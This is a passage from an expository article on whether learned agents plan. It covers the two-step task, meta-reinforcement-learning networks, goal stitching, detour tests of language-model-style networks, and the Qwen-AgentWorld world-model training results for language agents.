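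The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the player values both screens at 0.5, chooses left, lands on red and wins. A model-free learner that credits the win to the original choice now values left more highly and repeats it. A planner credits the win to the red screen. If the value of red rises to 0.6, the planner's values are

left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

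The planner therefore switches to right, because right is the better way back to red. After a rare transition and no win, the predictions are reversed:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | stays | stays |
| Common transition, no win | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, win | stays | switches |
| Rare transition, no win | switches | stays |

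Seventeen people played 201 trials each. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. A mixture of the two accounts described their choices best, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Individuals differed, and the effect of winning clearly depended on the type of transition in ten of the 17.

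Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched the players' choices. Daw and colleagues concluded that this challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner in the brain. The textbook distinction between model-free and model-based algorithms may therefore not correspond to two separate systems in people.

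### Model-free learners that look like planners

The original task gives players little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, an optimised planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning doesn't improve performance on this task. A player who behaves like a model-free learner on this task may therefore be able to plan but see no reason to.

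Akam and colleagues then studied a simpler version of the task in which planning earns more reward. The common transition has a probability of 0.8, and the agent makes no further choice on the coloured screens. One colour gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

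In this version, however, the simple model-free agent also produced the planner's pattern of staying and switching. Its update ignores transitions, so the pattern must come from its preferences before the trial. An action it strongly prefers is usually the right one. After the right action, 80% of trials have either a common transition with a win or a rare transition without one, compared with 20% after the wrong action. The agent tends to repeat its choice after these events because they usually follow an action it already strongly preferred. Adding a term to the statistical analysis for whether the choice was correct removed the false sign of planning.

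Other model-free agents are harder to detect. One of them, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", treats the outcome of the last trial as part of its current state. It therefore has four states, one for each combination of colour and result, and learns separate action values for each. It ends up with a fixed habit:

- After a win on blue or a loss on red, choose left.
- After a win on red or a loss on blue, choose right.

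If the agent chooses left, lands on red and wins, the habit makes it switch, just as a planner would, even though the agent never predicts where an action leads. Only the last trial affects the agent's choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials, so a statistical analysis that covers more trials can tell them apart.

A "latent-state" agent passes that analysis too. It estimates which colour is currently more likely to be rewarded and has a fixed rule for what to do in each case. If it assigns each colour a 0.5 probability of being the better one, a win on red raises red's probability to 0.8. A second win on red raises it to about 0.94, or slightly less if the agent allows for a swap between trials. This agent did about as well as the planner, and its pattern of choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting both models to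 all the choices and comparing how well each model predicted them.

The latent-state agent has a model of something, because it infers a hidden fact about the world from evidence, but it doesn't predict where left and right lead. Their usual destinations are built into its rule for choosing actions, so if the two actions swapped destinations, it would reliably choose the wrong one.

### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

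Training can produce such strategies without anyone designing them by hand. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on another version of the two-step task. The training algorithm was A2C, a model-free method that adjusts a policy together with a value estimate. Choosing left led to blue and choosing right led to red, each with probability 0.75. In each episode, one colour was rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network had to discover which was which. The better choice was therefore rewarded on 70% of trials and the worse one on 30%.

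After training, the network's choices followed the planner's pattern. It could adapt within an episode even with fixed weights, because two kinds of learning operate at different speeds:

1. During an episode, the network receives its latest reward as an input, and its activations carry information about past trials forward. Its choices can change although its weights don't.
2. Over many training episodes, A2C adjusts the weights so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely.
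3. A network that handles rare transitions correctly earns more, so training favours weights that do this. The weights come to contain a learning procedure, which the activations carry out.

Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. When they withheld the reward input, the network performed at chance because it no longer had any information about which colour was rewarded.

The procedure a network learns can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it. In each episode of one experiment, the network chose five times from 11 options. One of the first ten options paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The 11th paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which option paid 5. The trained network chose the 11th option once and then took the 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the first ten options one by one until the 5 turned up, then staying with it, would earn 11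 on average. Because the 11th option was informative in every episode, a fixed routine of reading its payoff and choosing the option it indicated would produce the same behaviour as foresight, so the result doesn't establish that the network looked ahead.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges that the two-step result has other interpretations, citing Akam and colleagues. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An (2022) tested some of these by training recurrent networks on the task and fitting several models to the networks' choice probabilities. Planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' internal activity came closer to a latent-state representation. Model-free training can therefore produce behaviour that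 looks model-based in a network that does not plan ahead.

### Many tasks and many goals

These experiments train across tasks, which differs from training across goals. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, whereas the two-step network has to infer from its rewards which colour is worth reaching. It therefore needs a memory even though it observes its current state.

The two-step experiment used the same transition probabilities in every episode, and its tasks were two goals in one environment, with the goal hidden. An ideal network needs to know very little about the dynamics to do well. A win on red is equally good evidence about red however the network got there, and going right is the best way back to red whether it works 60% or 90% of the time. The network's switch after a rare win shows that its behaviour depends on which transition is more likely, but not that it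 contains the probability itself. The myopic agents of Richens and colleagues had the same limitation.

The weights also encode whatever stays constant during training. *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes networks that repeatedly chose between two options with unknown chances of reward. In some training sets the two chances always added up to 1, so a loss on one option was evidence that the other was better. Networks trained on these pairs used this relationship well, but when the two chances were unrelated, their implicit model of the training tasks no longer fit, and they did worse than networks trained on unrelated chances.

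If the dynamics vary too, as in ForkWorld, the agent has to work out where its actions lead, which gives it a reason to track transitions. With enough variety, it needs an approximate causal model, according to Richens and Everitt's theorem. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) analysed 17 mice on a two-step task of this kind, in which the usual destinations of the two actions occasionally swapped. An agent with a fixed rule for which action to take for each colour would fail after each swap until it learned a new rule.

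Ji-An and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals in this and other tasks. Networks with one to four units predicted those choices better than more than 30 standard models, including model-free, model-based and Bayesian ones. The networks have many more adjustable parameters, but all the models were compared on trials that were not used to fit them. So neither model-free nor model-based learning, as textbooks define them, fully describes the animals' behaviour.

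### New goals, stitched routes and changed layouts

Artificial agents face a similar test when they must reach a goal from a starting point that no trip in their training data connects to it. Suppose an agent's records of the maze contain trips from A to C and trips from C to F, but none from A to F. Combining these trips to get from A to F is called stitching. A planner can stitch by following its predictions from one trip into the other. DG learning can too, because its update for B uses the stored distance from C to F, whichever trip that distance came from. A method that learns only which states follow others within a single recorded trip would have no example of F following A.

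OGBench, a 2024 collection of tests for goal-conditioned agents, includes mazes in which the recorded trips are deliberately short, so reaching a distant goal requires stitching parts of different trips together. Success in these mazes shows that an agent's values combine information from different trips, but not that the agent predicts intermediate states when it acts.

Changed layouts are a harder test for stored values. The distance to a goal depends on every wall along the way, while the success of a single step depends on the walls nearby, so a learned rule for single steps may still work in a new maze when most of the learned distances are wrong. In 2025, Sobal and colleagues compared model-free methods with planning that uses a learned dynamics model. They tested both on simulated navigation tasks, using agents that learned from recorded trips without rewards. Model-free methods, including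 goal-conditioned ones, benefited most from large amounts of good data. Planning needed less data and generalised better to unseen layouts, and it was about level with the leading model-free methods at stitching, which means combining parts of different recorded trips into a new route.

These results fit the predictions for the six rooms. Values learned for many goals can replace a model while the environment stays the same, but planning has a clearer advantage once the environment changes. An agent that fails in a new layout may still have values that correctly describe the old one, so the failure doesn't prove that the old layout couldn't be recovered from those values.

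### Language models and detours

Researchers have also given these tests to language models. In an early attempt, described in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 played 20 rounds of the two-step task in text form. Its choices followed the planner's pattern, and the paper concludes that GPT-3 used a deliberate model-based approach. Akam and colleagues' objections apply here too, since a rule linking the last outcome to the next choice would produce the same pattern.

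Detours test a broader range of knowledge. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues took networks of the type used in language models and trained them to give turn-by-turn directions in New York. The directions were nearly always valid, but after forced detours they often failed to lead to the destination. Maps reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets that don't exist.

A detour puts the network in positions it would rarely reach by following its own directions. It isn't strictly a revaluation test, because neither the streets nor the destination changes. Failure on detours shows that the implied map is incomplete or inconsistent away from the usual routes. This failure doesn't contradict the recovery theorems, which assume competence at a much wider range of goals.

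In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks can use what they have learned to answer new questions. Networks that had learned to predict planetary orbits accurately did not apply Newton's laws when the researchers adapted them to other physics tasks. Learning to predict orbits had not given them a model they could use for those tasks.

### Explicit world-model training for language agents

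If training on many tasks gave language agents a complete model that they already used well, teaching them to predict their environment should add little. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team tested such training on a model with 35 billion parameters. The model received an action, such as a terminal command, together with the history so far, and had to predict the environment's response. Reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions. During this stage the model didn't use any tools or carry out any tasks. The team then gave it tasks that require many actions, without further training:

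| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (digital office work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training had included no data from the Claw-Eval or BFCL domains, so the gains were not limited to familiar environments.

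The team also examined the explicit predictions that the model wrote before acting on Terminal-Bench. The share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, the model predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before choosing a route, so it added the addresses to the recipient list and solved the task.

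This is some of the most direct evidence that a language agent uses a model of its environment, because the prediction comes before the action and the action fits it. But the team did not test whether altering a prediction would change the action. The accuracy figures also cover only the steps where each version of the language model wrote a prediction, and the difficulty of those steps may differ between versions.

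It is less clear that learning to predict the environment caused the gains. The trained model was compared with itself before the training, not with a model that received an equal amount of reinforcement learning on something else. *Qwen-AgentWorld* notes that prediction also exercises reasoning, instruction following and the handling of long texts. It also reports that the standard version of the 35-billion-parameter model, which had no world-model training, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on a related test, QwenClawBench. Prediction training brought an earlier version of the model to roughly the same level, with scores of 64.9 and 49.4.

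An explicit model can also help by generating training experience, as in Dyna. A separate agent was trained on web searches generated by a larger world model and set in fictional worlds, so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. Its WideSearch score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained for the same time with a real search engine scored 45.6. The simulated search engine was designed to leave full answers out of its summaries. Agents trained on it learned to open about four pages per task, compared with about 1.5 for those trained on the real one. The advantage therefore came at least partly from making the simulation more demanding than real search, rather than more accurate.
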